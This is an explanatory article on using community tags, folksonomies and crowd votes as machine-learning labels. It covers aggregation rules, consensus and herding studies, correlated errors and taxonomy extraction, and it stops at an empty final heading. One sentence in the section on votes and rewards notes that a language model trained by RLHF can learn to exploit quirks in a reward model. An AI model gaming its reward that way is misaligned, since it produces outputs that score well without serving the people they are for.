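# Community tags and crowd votes as training labels for machine learning

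## What is a folksonomy, and how does a tag become a training label?

A folksonomy is the set of records created when many people tag shared items such as photos, songs, web pages or posts, together with the categories that emerge from those records. Tags are keywords that users choose themselves. They became popular in the early 2000s on the bookmarking site Delicious (then written del.icio.us) and the photo-sharing site Flickr. Machine learning researchers later found another use for the records. A program that learns to recognise what is in a picture needs examples with the answer attached. That answer is called a label, and people who tag photos have already supplied something very similar for free.

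Suppose five people tag a photo of a cheetah on a Kenyan plain. Ana, who took it, types *cheetah*, *kenya* and *mytrip*. Ben types *cheetah* and *cat*, Chloe types *cat* and *cute*, and Dev types *cheetah* and *kenya*. Eva mistakenly types *leopard*. In a training set, this photo has to become a single row that pairs its pixels with the answer the model should learn to give. The five people used six different tags, so somebody has to choose a rule for turning these tags into that answer.

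### Free tags and fixed categories

Thomas Vander Wal coined the word "folksonomy" on 24 July 2004, on a closed mailing list for information architects. Gene Smith had asked the day before whether the informal classification on sites like Flickr had a name. Eric Scheid suggested "folk classification", and Vander Wal combined "folk" with "taxonomy". *Folksonomy Coinage and Definition* (Vander Wal, 2007) defines a folksonomy as the result of free, personal tagging in a social setting, by people who use the information and want to find it again. Vander Wal considered the tag, the object and the tagger's identity its three core elements. Knowing the tagger's identity helps with ambiguous words, because a reader can look up what else that person used the word for.

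Joho the Blog's *What is a folksonomy anyway?* compares Vander Wal's usage with a narrower one, in which a folksonomy is the order that emerges once some tags prove more popular than others. Both senses matter for training, because a researcher downloads the raw records and hopes to find the emergent order in them.

In a taxonomy, by contrast, somebody fixes the categories in advance, arranges them in a hierarchy, and gives each item one place in it. Golder and Huberman, in *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*, an early study of Delicious, illustrate the difference with a researcher who wants to file an article about African cats. In a tree of folders, she must decide whether the cats or the continent comes first, and anyone who looks in *africa/cats* will miss what she put in *cats/africa*. With tags she can use both words, but she has no rule for how specific to be. *Cheetah*,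 *cat* and *animal* are all reasonable words for the same creature, and people choose differently depending on what they know and need.

Trant's *Tagging, Folksonomy and Art Museums* describes the same contrast in museums. Museums write one authoritative record for each work of art, while users tag the different aspects they respond to, often out of personal interest. According to *An Overview of Social Tagging and Applications*, by Gupta, Li and colleagues, folksonomies match users' real needs and language, but precision is not their advantage, and they are better than nothing where traditional classification is not viable. That may be enough for finding a lost bookmark, but a training label needs to be more precise because the model is trained to reproduce it as the right answer.

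### Users, tags, items

Hotho, Jäschke and colleagues, in *BibSonomy*, gave the folksonomy a formal definition. Leaving aside an optional hierarchy among each user's tags, it is a tuple

$$F = (U, T, R, Y), \qquad Y \subseteq U \times T \times R$$

where *U* is the set of users, *T* the set of tags, *R* the set of resources (the items) and *Y* the set of tag assignments. Each assignment is a triple. The triple (Ben, *cat*, photo 1) records that Ben put the tag *cat* on photo 1, and the cheetah photo contributes ten such triples in all. One user's share of the folksonomy is a "personomy", and everything that one user attached to one item is a "post".

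Real folksonomies contain many tags overall but few for most items. *Network Properties of Folksonomies*, by Cattuto, Schmitz and colleagues, describes 17,362,212 tag assignments collected from Delicious in July 2005, which linked 75,242 users, 533,191 tags and 3,158,297 web pages. That is about five and a half assignments per page, and one user can account for several of them. A few pages receive a great deal of tagging, and most receive little. On CiteULike, a site where researchers tag scientific articles, Lambiotte and Ausloos (2005), in *Collaborative tagging as a tripartite network*, counted 4,453 users and found that the most widely held article was held by 40 of them. A photo with five taggers therefore doesn't have unusually few.

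Vander Wal (2005), in *Explaining and Showing Broad and Narrow Folksonomies*, called a folksonomy broad when many people tag the same item, each in their own vocabulary, as on Delicious. In a narrow folksonomy, such as Flickr's, the owner and perhaps a few others supply the tags. A broad folksonomy yields a count for each tag. Loose Wire Blog relays an example from Vander Wal in which 166 Delicious users had tagged the design magazine Moco Loco *design*, 44 *architecture*, 28 *art* and 15 *furniture*.

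Whether a site keeps tag counts also depends on how it stores the tags. Marlow (2006), in *ht06 tagging paper taxonomy*, a summary of a paper with Mor Naaman, Marc Davis and danah boyd, distinguishes sites that pool an item's tags in a set from sites that keep them in a bag. A set holds each word once, however many people would have typed it. A bag keeps every entry and so preserves the frequencies. Flickr used a set and Delicious a bag. Letting more people add tags to a set can add new words but no counts. By January 2005 Flickr let friends and family add tags, which Vander Wal (2005), in *Folksonomy Explanations*, regarded as a broadening, but if three people had agreed on *cheetah*, the photo would still have had only one *cheetah* tag.

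### Three rules for making the label

Before any rule applies, somebody has to choose which words can serve as labels. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, a Facebook study that trained image models on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photos, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) selected a list of hashtags and downloaded photos carrying at least one of them. They then merged synonyms using the dictionary database WordNet, so that #brownbear and #ursusarctos became one label, and discarded any hashtags not on the list. Suppose the list for the cheetah photo contains only animals. *Kenya*, *mytrip* and *cute* drop out, which leaves *cheetah* from three people, *cat* from two and *leopard* from one.

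Under the simplest rule, any tag used at least once becomes a label. Mahajan and colleagues followed this rule, giving each of a photo's *k* surviving hashtags a target of 1/*k*. The cheetah photo then becomes one third cheetah, one third cat and one third leopard, so Eva's mistake counts as much as the word three people chose. In a narrow folksonomy there is often no alternative, because the data contain no counts.

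A threshold sets how many people must agree on a word before it becomes a label. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, by von Ahn and Dabbish, describes the threshold used in the ESP Game, which went online in August 2003. The game showed the same image to two strangers who could not communicate, and they scored when both typed the same word. That word became a label once *X* separate pairs had agreed on it. Von Ahn and Dabbish described *X* = 1 as lenient and *X* = 40 as strict, and they ran the game at *X* = 1. Even at *X* = 1, two people must type the same word, so *leopard* would not become a label if only one person typed it. On the cheetah photo, a minimum of two taggers keeps *cheetah* and *cat*, and a minimum of three keeps only *cheetah*.

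A proportion turns the counts into shares. Three of the six surviving assignments are *cheetah*, so it gets 0.50, while *cat* gets 0.33 and *leopard* gets 0.17. People who enter more tags have more influence on these shares. Lambiotte and Ausloos avoid that in their own network by splitting one unit of weight among all the tags a user gives an item. Under that scheme, Ben contributes half a unit each to *cheetah* and *cat*, and the shares shift a little.

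| Rule | cheetah | cat | leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use, equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Threshold of two people, equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Threshold of three people | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportion of assignments | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Proportion, one unit per person | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

None of these rows is simply correct. The strict threshold removes the error, but it also removes *cat*, which is true of the animal in the photo. The proportions are easy to misread as probabilities. A share of 0.33 for *cat* means that a third of the animal words people typed were *cat*, not that the animal has a one-in-three chance of being a cat. A low share can come from a mistake, like Eva's, or from a true word that most people found too general to type.

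Every rule in the table also adds up over users, leaving a list of items and tags, so the training set doesn't record who applied each tag. Lambiotte and Ausloos point out that this loses differences between users, such as a jazz lover's tendency to use more specific tags for jazz bands than other listeners do. Vander Wal thought the tagger's identity was essential for working out what a tag means.

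### What the model does with the row

Supervised learning trains a model on labeled examples. The model receives an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each possible label, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to move its output closer to the target. Mahajan and colleagues measured the gap between output and target with the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i t_i \log p_i$, where $t_i$ is the target for label *i* and $p_i$ is the model's probability for it. For a given target, the cross-entropy is smallest when the model's probabilities match the target.

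The choice of rule changes what the model learns. Suppose the model currently gives the photo 0.7 for *cheetah*, 0.2 for *cat* and 0.1 for *leopard*. With the three-person threshold, training pushes *cheetah* up towards 1. With the any-use rule, it pushes *cheetah* down towards one third, although the model was right. One photo changes the model only slightly. Across thousands of similar photos, the model settles near the average target, so stray mistakes like Eva's largely average out, but the model still learns mistakes that most taggers share.

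### What the person was trying to do

"Crowd label" covers any label that many non-experts supply, and the three main kinds differ in what people were doing when they supplied it.

Golder and Huberman concluded from their data that Delicious users bookmark primarily for their own benefit, even if the result may be useful to everybody. Marlow lists other motives, including sharing with friends and drawing attention to one's own work, and Gupta and colleagues add the wish to express an opinion. These motives produce tags such as *toread* and *seen live*, which music fans put on bands on Last.fm. Such tags are useful to the people who write them, but a model cannot learn from a song's audio whether somebody once went to the concert. A missing tag is harder to interpret. Chloe did not type *cheetah*, but that isn't evidence that she thought the animal was something else. When Mahajan and colleagues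 tried a separate yes-or-no output for each hashtag, which treated every absent hashtag as a "no", the results were significantly worse. They suggested that this design may need more tuning and a method for filling in missing labels.

Annotators answer a question that a researcher has set. The researcher writes instructions, fixes the permitted answers, and pays people to apply them, often through a marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Volunteers can do the same work. *Folksonomies in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, by Østerlund, Jackson and colleagues, discusses Snapshot Serengeti, where volunteers name the species in photos from African camera traps, using definitions set by zoologists. Unlike a missing tag, a label that annotators leave out is informative, because they were all asked the same question. Mahajan and colleagues used this kind of annotation to recheck their model's apparent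 errors. They showed each one to five people and accepted the model's answer if at least four judged it correct.

The ESP Game falls between tagging and annotation. Players had to enter the same word as a partner who saw the same image, but they were not told to describe it. In four months, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels, but Gupta and colleagues report the criticism that matching rewards the easiest word, such as a colour, over the most informative one. The designers had partly anticipated this problem and barred each agreed word from later rounds on the same image to force more specific guesses.

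Votes and ratings record approval. Someone who clicks "Like" on a post or marks an answer as helpful indicates that it deserves to rank higher, without describing it or giving a reason. The voter may have found the answer accurate or funny, or may just have agreed with it.

### From votes to rewards

Votes matter for training because some tasks, such as giving advice, have no single right answer to use as a label, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. Records of these choices are called preference data. A reward model learns from them to give any reply a score.

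Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses those scores to train another model, usually a language model. It produces a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. People judged the original pairs, but they don't score these new replies, so the language model can learn to exploit any quirk in the reward model's scores.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option *i* a score $s_i$ and sets the probability that a person prefers *i* to *j* at

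$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Suppose that 75 of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than B's. If 60 of 100 prefer B to reply C, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and B's score is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 higher than C's. A's score is then about 1.50 higher than C's, so the formula predicts that roughly 82 of 100 people would prefer A to C, even though nobody compared the two. To train a reward model, researchers have a neural network produce the scores and adjust it until the formula gives people's actual choices the highest possible probability.

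That prediction depends on the assumption that a single scale applies to everyone. If half of the crowd loves A and hates B while the other half feels the reverse, the formula gives A and B equal scores, just as it would if nobody had a preference. The training set no longer shows who disagreed with whom, which is also what was lost when the cheetah photo's ten triples became three numbers.

Any crowd label, whether it began as a tag or a vote, therefore raises the questions of whether the crowd agrees and whether what it agrees on is what the model should learn. Golder and Huberman found that the proportions of tags on a web page become remarkably stable, which addresses only the first question. If all five people had typed *cute* under Ana's photo, they would have agreed completely, but a model for identifying wildlife would have learned nothing about cheetahs from their tags.

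## Do free taggers come to agree, and does agreement make the tags right?

Golder and Huberman found their stable proportions on 212 web pages that appeared on Delicious's "popular" page over a few days in late June 2005. They collected every bookmark ever saved for these pages, 19,422 in all, and followed each tag's share of a page's total as the bookmarks accumulated. Although anyone could add any word, each tag's share was usually nearly constant after the first 100 or so bookmarks. The shares for one page settled at least 100 days before its burst of popularity.

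The evidence is thinner than the totals suggest. The average page had about 92 bookmarks, so the finding must rest mainly on pages with more bookmarks, and Golder and Huberman illustrate it with plots of only two pages. Some of the flattening is also arithmetic. One more tag can move a word's share by at most one percentage point on a page with 100 tags, and by at most a tenth of a point on a page with 1,000. In *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (2013), Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues, including Huberman, simulated taggers who picked one of five words at random, and the words' shares flattened too. But the random words all ended up with similar shares, whereas on real items a few words are far more common than the rest.

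### Testing for a stable shape

Halpin, Robu and Shepherd (2007), in *The Complex Dynamics of Collaborative Tagging*, replaced inspection by eye with two measurements. The first was whether a page's tags follow a power law, a curve on which the number of uses falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly. If *f*(*r*) is the number of uses of the tag in rank *r*, then

$$f(r) = \frac{f(1)}{r^{a}}$$

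On 500 popular Delicious sites, with about 2,075 users each, the exponent *a* averaged 1.22 and barely varied (standard deviation 0.03). If the top tag on such a site has 1,000 uses, the curve predicts about 430 for the second tag and 60 for the tenth. Tags ranked seven to ten were rarer than the curve predicts. Halpin and colleagues wondered whether the number of tags that Delicious suggested to its users had caused this dip.

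Less popular sites, with about 286 users each, gave a very different result. Their exponents averaged 3.9 with a standard deviation of 4.63, which Halpin and colleagues considered little more than noise. That seems inconsistent with a simple rule that 100 bookmarks are enough. The shares of the leading tags may settle well before the whole list takes on a regular shape. Most pages on Delicious received only a handful of tags, far too few for either to happen.

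For the second measurement, Halpin and colleagues compared each site's tags from month to month. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Over histories of up to 35 months, the divergence fell close to zero, often within a few months. However, the test covered only popular sites whose final tags already followed a power law, so it shows how such sites settle but not how many sites do. Wagner and colleagues found two further problems. When they compared distributions after every ten new tags, the divergence also fell towards zero for random tagging, only slightly more slowly. They also found that the lognormal, another steeply falling curve, fitted the tags people had given Twitter users as well as the power law did.

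Neither measurement tests whether the tags are true. If everybody who typed *cheetah* under a photo had typed *leopard* instead, and vice versa, the count at each rank would be the same and the curve would not change. In *Emergence of Consensus and Shared Vocabularies in Collaborative Tagging Systems*, the longer journal version of the study, Robu, Halpin and Shepherd (2009) state that they assume the most-used tags describe a page best. For accuracy, they cite a comparison by Heymann and colleagues, who found Delicious tags accurate on the whole, though a large proportion already appeared in the page's title or in pages linked to it.

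### A crowd that only copies

Golder and Huberman explained their stable shares with Eggenberger and Pólya's 1923 model of contagious disease. An urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each draw stands for a tagger who copies an earlier tagger chosen at random.

The share of red balls always settles, because each new ball counts for less than the one before, but the level it settles at is random. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to have gained two red balls, one of each colour, or two black ones. Every possible split is also equally likely after any larger number of draws, so in the long run the share of red is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100%. One run may settle near 90% red and the next near 30%. Golder and Huberman thought their plots of real tags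 were indistinguishable from simulated runs of this urn.

If red stands for the right tag and black for a wrong one, and we start with two red balls and one black, the right tag's long-run share behaves like the larger of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. That share is below a half only if both numbers are, which has a probability of ½ × ½, so the wrong tag ends up with the majority in one run out of four. Its lead is then as stable as the right tag's would have been, so we can't tell which tag won from the fact that a plot of the shares has gone flat.

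The number of starting balls matters as well as their ratio. With 20 right balls and 10 wrong ones, the wrong tag wins only about 3% of the time. If 30 people tag an item before seeing each other's tags, later copying can do much less harm than if it starts after only three people have tagged it.

Real taggers also invent words, which the urn model does not allow. Cattuto, Loreto and Pietronero added invention in *Collaborative Tagging and Semiotic Dynamics*. In their model, the next tag is a new word with a small probability *p*. Otherwise it is a copy of an earlier tag, and recent tags are more likely to be copied than old ones. With *p* set to 0.06 for the tags that appear alongside *blog* on Delicious, and to 0.03 for those alongside the narrower term *ajax*, the model closely matched the real frequencies. Copying with a little invention is therefore enough to produce realistic tag counts,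 but other kinds of behaviour could produce the same curve, so the match does not show that people actually tag this way.

### Imitation or shared knowledge?

People might agree because they copy each other or because they know the same things. Delicious encouraged copying by showing anyone who saved a page the tags others had most often given it. Golder and Huberman pointed out that rarer tags, which the site did not display, also came to make up stable shares of a page's tags, and they took this as a sign of shared knowledge. This argument is weak by itself, because shares also stabilize when people tag at random.

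Bollen and Halpin (2009), in *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies*, tested how suggestions affect tagging. They randomly assigned 300 people to tag 11 websites with or without suggestions, and analysed the 222 who tagged anything. They used sites that Delicious users had tagged *lifestyle*, so that tagging them wouldn't require specialist knowledge. The suggestion group saw each site's seven most popular Delicious tags before they started. The two groups supplied almost equal numbers of tags, 3,694 with suggestions and 3,556 without.

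Both groups produced a few very common tags and a long tail of rare ones, but the tags from the group without suggestions fitted a power law more closely. That group's top seven tags included 52% of the seven popular Delicious tags, or between three and four of them. The figure for the group that saw suggestions was 81%, about two tags more.

Bollen and Halpin also measured how often individuals used the suggested words. These made up 57% of all tags in the suggestion group and 35% in the other, where nobody had seen them. To separate copying from coincidence, they divided the increase by the room there was for one:

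$$\text{imitation rate} = \frac{m_{\text{with}} - m_{\text{without}}}{1 - m_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *m* is the share of tags that match a suggestion. The rate averaged 0.36 across the 11 sites, so roughly a third of the tags that would not otherwise have matched a suggestion did. Bollen and Halpin concluded that background knowledge matters much more than imitation. Their data support that conclusion for the shape of the curve. But the suggestions stayed the same throughout the experiment, whereas on a live site copied tags influence later suggestions. The experiment measured only one round of copying, so it could not show how far copying compounds.

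Wagner and colleagues studied a live system, Twitter lists, where taggers have little opportunity to copy each other. Users sort accounts into lists, and a list's title works as a tag for every account on it. Users choose the title first and do not see how others have listed an account unless they go looking. To measure agreement, the researchers compared each item's ranking of tags before and after new ones arrived, giving most weight to the top ten. A score of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no overlap. After 1,250 assignments, 90% of the heavily listed accounts scored 0.61 or more, while randomly generated tags stayed below 0.2. Tags on Delicious and the book site LibraryThing, where copying is easy, settled somewhat faster and at higher scores. In simulations, a mixture of 70% imitation and 30% background knowledge stabilised better than either alone.

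Free taggers do come to agree on items that many people have tagged, and a good part of that agreement doesn't depend on seeing each other's tags. This is moderately good news for anyone who wants labels, because agreement from shared knowledge carries information about the item that copied tags don't. But it also includes the crowd's shared mistakes, and it lasts only as long as the shared ideas do. For example, use of the tag *ajax* grew suddenly on pages that people had already tagged.

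### When voters see earlier votes

Votes are more susceptible to copying than tags because many sites show the running total next to the vote button. Two large randomised experiments measured this effect.

In the first study, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world's counts started from zero. This design let the researchers run the site's history eight times, which nobody can do with a real website.

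Different songs became hits in different worlds. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the people who chose independently. Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds than among the independent participants. Both effects grew in a second experiment, in which the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent participants. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

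A researcher who downloads the votes from a real site has the record of one such world. The voters in it seem to agree strongly, and the researcher cannot tell from the counts that another run would have produced different favourites.

In the second experiment, *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly altered the ratings of users' comments on a working news site that resembled Reddit, and compared them with unaltered ones. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. When the researchers had raised a comment's rating, the next viewer was 32% more likely to rate it favourably, and its average rating ended up 25% higher. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the result path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends on how it started. The boosted comments were no better on average than the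 others, since the researchers had chosen them at random.

Lowered ratings had no such lasting effect. They attracted some extra negative votes, but even more people responded with positive ones. Duncan Watts, one of the music-market researchers, suggested to MIT News that this asymmetry may arise simply because the site's users tend to vote positively anyway. Herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. A correction for herding that works on one part of a site may therefore be wrong for another.

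### Do crowds correct themselves?

The music market and the news site show that early votes influence later ones, but not that an early mistake lasts forever. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) argues that it usually fades. A worse option can keep its lead only if the chance that the next person picks it is at least as high as its current share. Suppose that 15% of people would choose option A over option B if left to themselves, but 95% of the early choosers happened to pick A. If later people compromise halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. A's share therefore drops, the next group sees a weaker signal, and B eventually takes over.

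Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experimental studies and found that the better option gained ground in all of them. In one, by Solomon Asch, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one person had already answered correctly. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking of songs for 12,207 participants and reported that the false popularity of most songs became real. Van de Rijt found that the better songs were recovering, but that the experiment ended before they had finished. In his own experiment, which had longer sequences of choices, the better option won every trial.

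A little algebra reconciles this with the urn. Let *x* be an option's current share, *q* the share of people who would choose it alone, and *λ* the weight people give to the crowd. The chance that the next person picks the option is

$$\lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,q$$

If *λ* is 1, this equals *x* for any *x*, so a lucky lead has no tendency to shrink, as in Pólya's urn. If *λ* is any lower, the share drifts towards *q*, and imitation affects only how long that takes, which can be a very long time. Suppose the first 100 people in van de Rijt's example have chosen, 95 of them for A. With *λ* at 0.5, B should take the lead after about 520 choices. With the 70% imitation that Wagner and colleagues used in their simulation, that takes nearly 1,600. Few tagged items or comments ever receive that many responses, so a training set will contain plenty of mistakes that more responses would have corrected.

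Van de Rijt's argument also assumes that people can see unpopular options as easily as popular ones, which is less likely when a site suggests tags or sorts them by votes. His "better" option is the one most people would choose without social influence, and he notes that it need not be truer. If most visitors to a photo site would call a cheetah a leopard without prompting, self-correction leads to the wrong tag.

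### What dependence costs

The usual reason to trust a majority is that individual mistakes cancel out. If five people answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the animal in a photo is a cheetah, and each is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (30.9%), exactly four (36.0%) and all five (16.8%). With 100 such people, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time.

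The calculation fails once people tend to be wrong about the same photos. The correlation *ρ* measures that tendency. It is 0 if one person's mistake has no bearing on another's, and 1 if they always go wrong together. When *n* votes all have the same correlation with each other, their average varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

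If the correlation *ρ* between votes is 0.3, 100 votes carry about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Adding voters hardly helps, because the effective number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation between voters' errors | 5 voters | 100 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

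The urn with two right balls and one wrong one provides a check on the formula. Each draw is right two times in three, and any two draws have a correlation of 0.25, so by the formula even an endless sequence should be worth only four independent votes. Four independent voters with that accuracy reach a correct majority 74% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties, and an endless sequence of draws from the urn does so 75% of the time. If the draws were independent, the majority of 100 would almost certainly be right.

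Voters can make correlated errors without any contact. Partners in the ESP Game could not copy each other, but two who both confuse cheetahs with leopards will still type the same wrong word. A blurred photo or a misleading caption also tends to lead everyone who looks at it to similar mistakes. Hiding the vote count removes only the correlation that comes from imitation.

Independence also helps only when the typical voter is right more often than wrong. If five people independently label an animal that is easily mistaken for another, and each is right 40% of the time, their majority is right 31.7% of the time. With 101 people, the majority is right about 2% of the time. For such animals, adding taggers makes the wrong label look more secure, and nobody can detect the error from the vote counts alone.

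## Can a usable set of concepts be extracted from tags?

Counting votes only works if people who mean the same thing use the same tag. Suppose 100 people tag a photo of a cheetah: 30 type *cheetah*, 25 *cheetahs*, 10 the French *guépard* and 35 *leopard*. *Leopard* gets the most votes, although 65 people named the right animal. Somebody has to group the words into classes before counting the votes, and a folksonomy doesn't include that grouping.

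An ambiguous tag can merge unrelated concepts, which is the opposite of the problem with synonyms. For example, *paper* can put origami and journal articles in one class. Whoever draws up the list of classes must also deal with tags at different levels of detail, such as *cheetah* and *animal*, and with personal tags such as *toread*.

Although people use many different tags, a fairly short list of classes could cover most of what they type, provided that somebody can sort out the words on it. In *Semantic Grounding of Tag Relatedness in Social Bookmarking Systems*, Cattuto, Benz and colleagues collected 2,454,546 different tags from Delicious in November 2006. The 10,000 most frequent, 0.4% of the list, made up 72% of all tag assignments.

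### Finding words with similar meanings

Counting how often people use tags together is an obvious way to find related tags, but it can miss synonyms. For *tobuy*, the tags that most often appeared in the same post were *shopping*, *books*, *book*, *design* and *toread*. Several name things to buy, but none means "I want to buy this". Someone who has typed *tobuy* has little reason to add *wishlist*, so synonyms may rarely appear together.

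They do tend to appear with the same third words. Cattuto and colleagues therefore described each tag by a vector, a list of numbers recording how many posts it shared with each of the 10,000 frequent tags. They set a tag's entry for itself to zero, so that two tags would count as similar for occurring in similar contexts and not for occurring together. They then compared vectors by their cosine:

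$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine of two tags is 0 if they share no context and 1 if they occur with the same words in the same proportions. Suppose *cheetah* appears 8 times with *wildlife* and 6 times with *africa*, while *cheetahs* appears 4 and 3 times. Their cosine is (32 + 18) / (10 × 5) = 1, even though one tag is twice as common as the other. But if *leopard* appears 6 times with *wildlife* and 8 times with *africa*, its cosine with *cheetah* is (48 + 48) / (10 × 10) = 0.96. Cheetahs and leopards are tagged in nearly the same contexts because the animals are alike, but a classifier is supposed to distinguish them.

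The same thing happened on Delicious. For *tobuy*, the closest tags by cosine included *wishlist*, *to buy* and *buyme*, so a researcher who wants to remove private tags can find them in groups. For *games*, they included *game* and its German and French equivalents, *spiel* and *jeu*. But the closest tag to *java* was *python*, a different programming language. The two had a cosine of 0.85, mostly because both often appear with *programming* and *development*, although people seldom tag the same page with both.

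To see how common such cases were, Cattuto and colleagues looked up each tag and its closest match in WordNet, which arranges groups of synonyms in a hierarchy. The closest tag was a true synonym in only about 18% of cases. A more computationally demanding version, which compares the items that tags are attached to, raised this to about 25%. When the match was two steps away in WordNet, it was nearly always another member of the same broader category, as *python* is to *java*.

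These percentages cover only pairs in which WordNet contains both words, and it contains just 61% of the 10,000 tags. They exclude matches such as *tobuy* and *buyme*, so they probably understate how well the method finds equivalent tags. The method still can't separate synonyms from siblings by itself, which is a serious problem for a list of classes, though a minor one for a search engine that suggests related pages.

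### Merging and splitting

One remedy is to merge only tags with a very high cosine similarity. Benz, Hotho and colleagues tried this on an older Delicious data set in *Semantics made by you and me* (2010) and chose a cutoff of 0.96. Lower cutoffs grouped unrelated words, and higher ones grouped very few. At 0.96, the method merged *color*, *colors* and *colour*, and also *oo*, *oop* and *objectoriented*. But it also created one huge group that included *beatles*, *coldplay*, *drums*, *guitar*, *lyrics* and *mp3*.

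Benz and colleagues considered the groups satisfactory in general, but the huge group would badly hurt a music classifier because it erases the difference between a guitar and a drum. A single cutoff evidently doesn't suit every subject. This one also barely reduced the vocabulary, from 373,690 tags to 373,572 groups.

Ambiguous tags need splitting instead. For each tag, Benz and colleagues took the ten tags that most often appeared with it and clustered them by cosine similarity, treating each cluster as a possible meaning. For *paper*, one cluster contained *origami* and *crafts*, and the other *research*, *article* and *writing*. *Training* split into education and fitness. However, *nyc* split into food, music, politics, and a mixture of travel, events and photography, even though it means the same city in all four. The method separates the topics people discuss under a tag, and only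 some of these are different meanings.

### Which tag is broader?

To put *cheetah* under *cat* and *cat* under *animal*, an algorithm needs some sign of which word is more general. Plain co-occurrence was poor at finding synonyms but is more helpful here. Cattuto and colleagues found that the tag most often used with a given tag was, on average, about half a level higher in WordNet's hierarchy. The tag closest by cosine similarity showed no such tendency.

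*Collaborative Creation of Communal Hierarchical Taxonomies in Social Tagging Systems* (Heymann and Garcia-Molina, 2006) presented a simple algorithm that turns flat tags into a tree. The algorithm measures how similar tags are by comparing the items they are attached to, links the tags that are similar enough, and treats the tags at the centre of that network as the most general. It then adds tags to the tree one at a time, from the most central to the least, and puts each under the most similar tag already there.

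The following example applies this to six invented tags. If each photo has a tag at most once, the cosine between two tags is the number of photos with both tags divided by the square root of the product of their individual photo counts.

| Pair of tags | Photos with each | Photos with both | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal, cat | 100, 36 | 30 | 0.50 |
| animal, dog | 100, 25 | 20 | 0.40 |
| animal, kenya | 100, 16 | 12 | 0.30 |
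| animal, cheetah | 100, 9 | 8 | 0.27 |
| cat, kitten | 36, 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| cat, cheetah | 36, 9 | 6 | 0.33 |
| cheetah, kenya | 9, 16 | 6 | 0.50 |

Suppose no other pair is above 0.17 and we link every pair above 0.25. We can measure how central a tag is by counting the shortest routes between other tags that pass through it, which is called its betweenness. If a pair of tags has two equally short routes, each counts as half. *Animal* scores 5, *cat* 4 and *cheetah* 1, and the others score 0.

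*Animal* therefore enters the tree first. *Cat* goes under it. *Cheetah* is more similar to *cat* (0.33) than to *animal* (0.27), so it goes under *cat*. *Kitten* also goes under *cat*, and *dog* under *animal*. *Kenya* is most similar to *cheetah*, which gives this tree:

- animal
  - cat
    - cheetah
      - kenya
    - kitten
  - dog

Five of the six tags are placed correctly, but *Kenya* is wrongly placed as a kind of cheetah. The algorithm detects that two tags are associated, but not whether the association is "is a kind of", "lives in" or something else. The error might not bother someone browsing photos, but if somebody used the tree to add missing broader labels, every photo tagged *Kenya* would also be labelled *cheetah*, *cat* and *animal*.

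The algorithm can also get the order wrong, since a tag may be central because it is popular rather than general. Lorince, Zorowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Wisdom of the Few?*, cite classic psychological research in which people preferred words at an intermediate level, such as "dog", to "mammal" or "terrier". If hardly anyone types *animal*, *cat* may be more central, and the algorithm will put *animal* underneath it.

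Benz and colleagues extended this approach by merging synonyms first and giving each meaning of an ambiguous tag its own place in the tree. They also used a simpler measure of a tag's generality, the number of other tags it appears with. These changes address the problems with *paper* and *colour*, but the tree is still built from co-occurrence, so they would not change Kenya's position.

### Checking a tree against a reference

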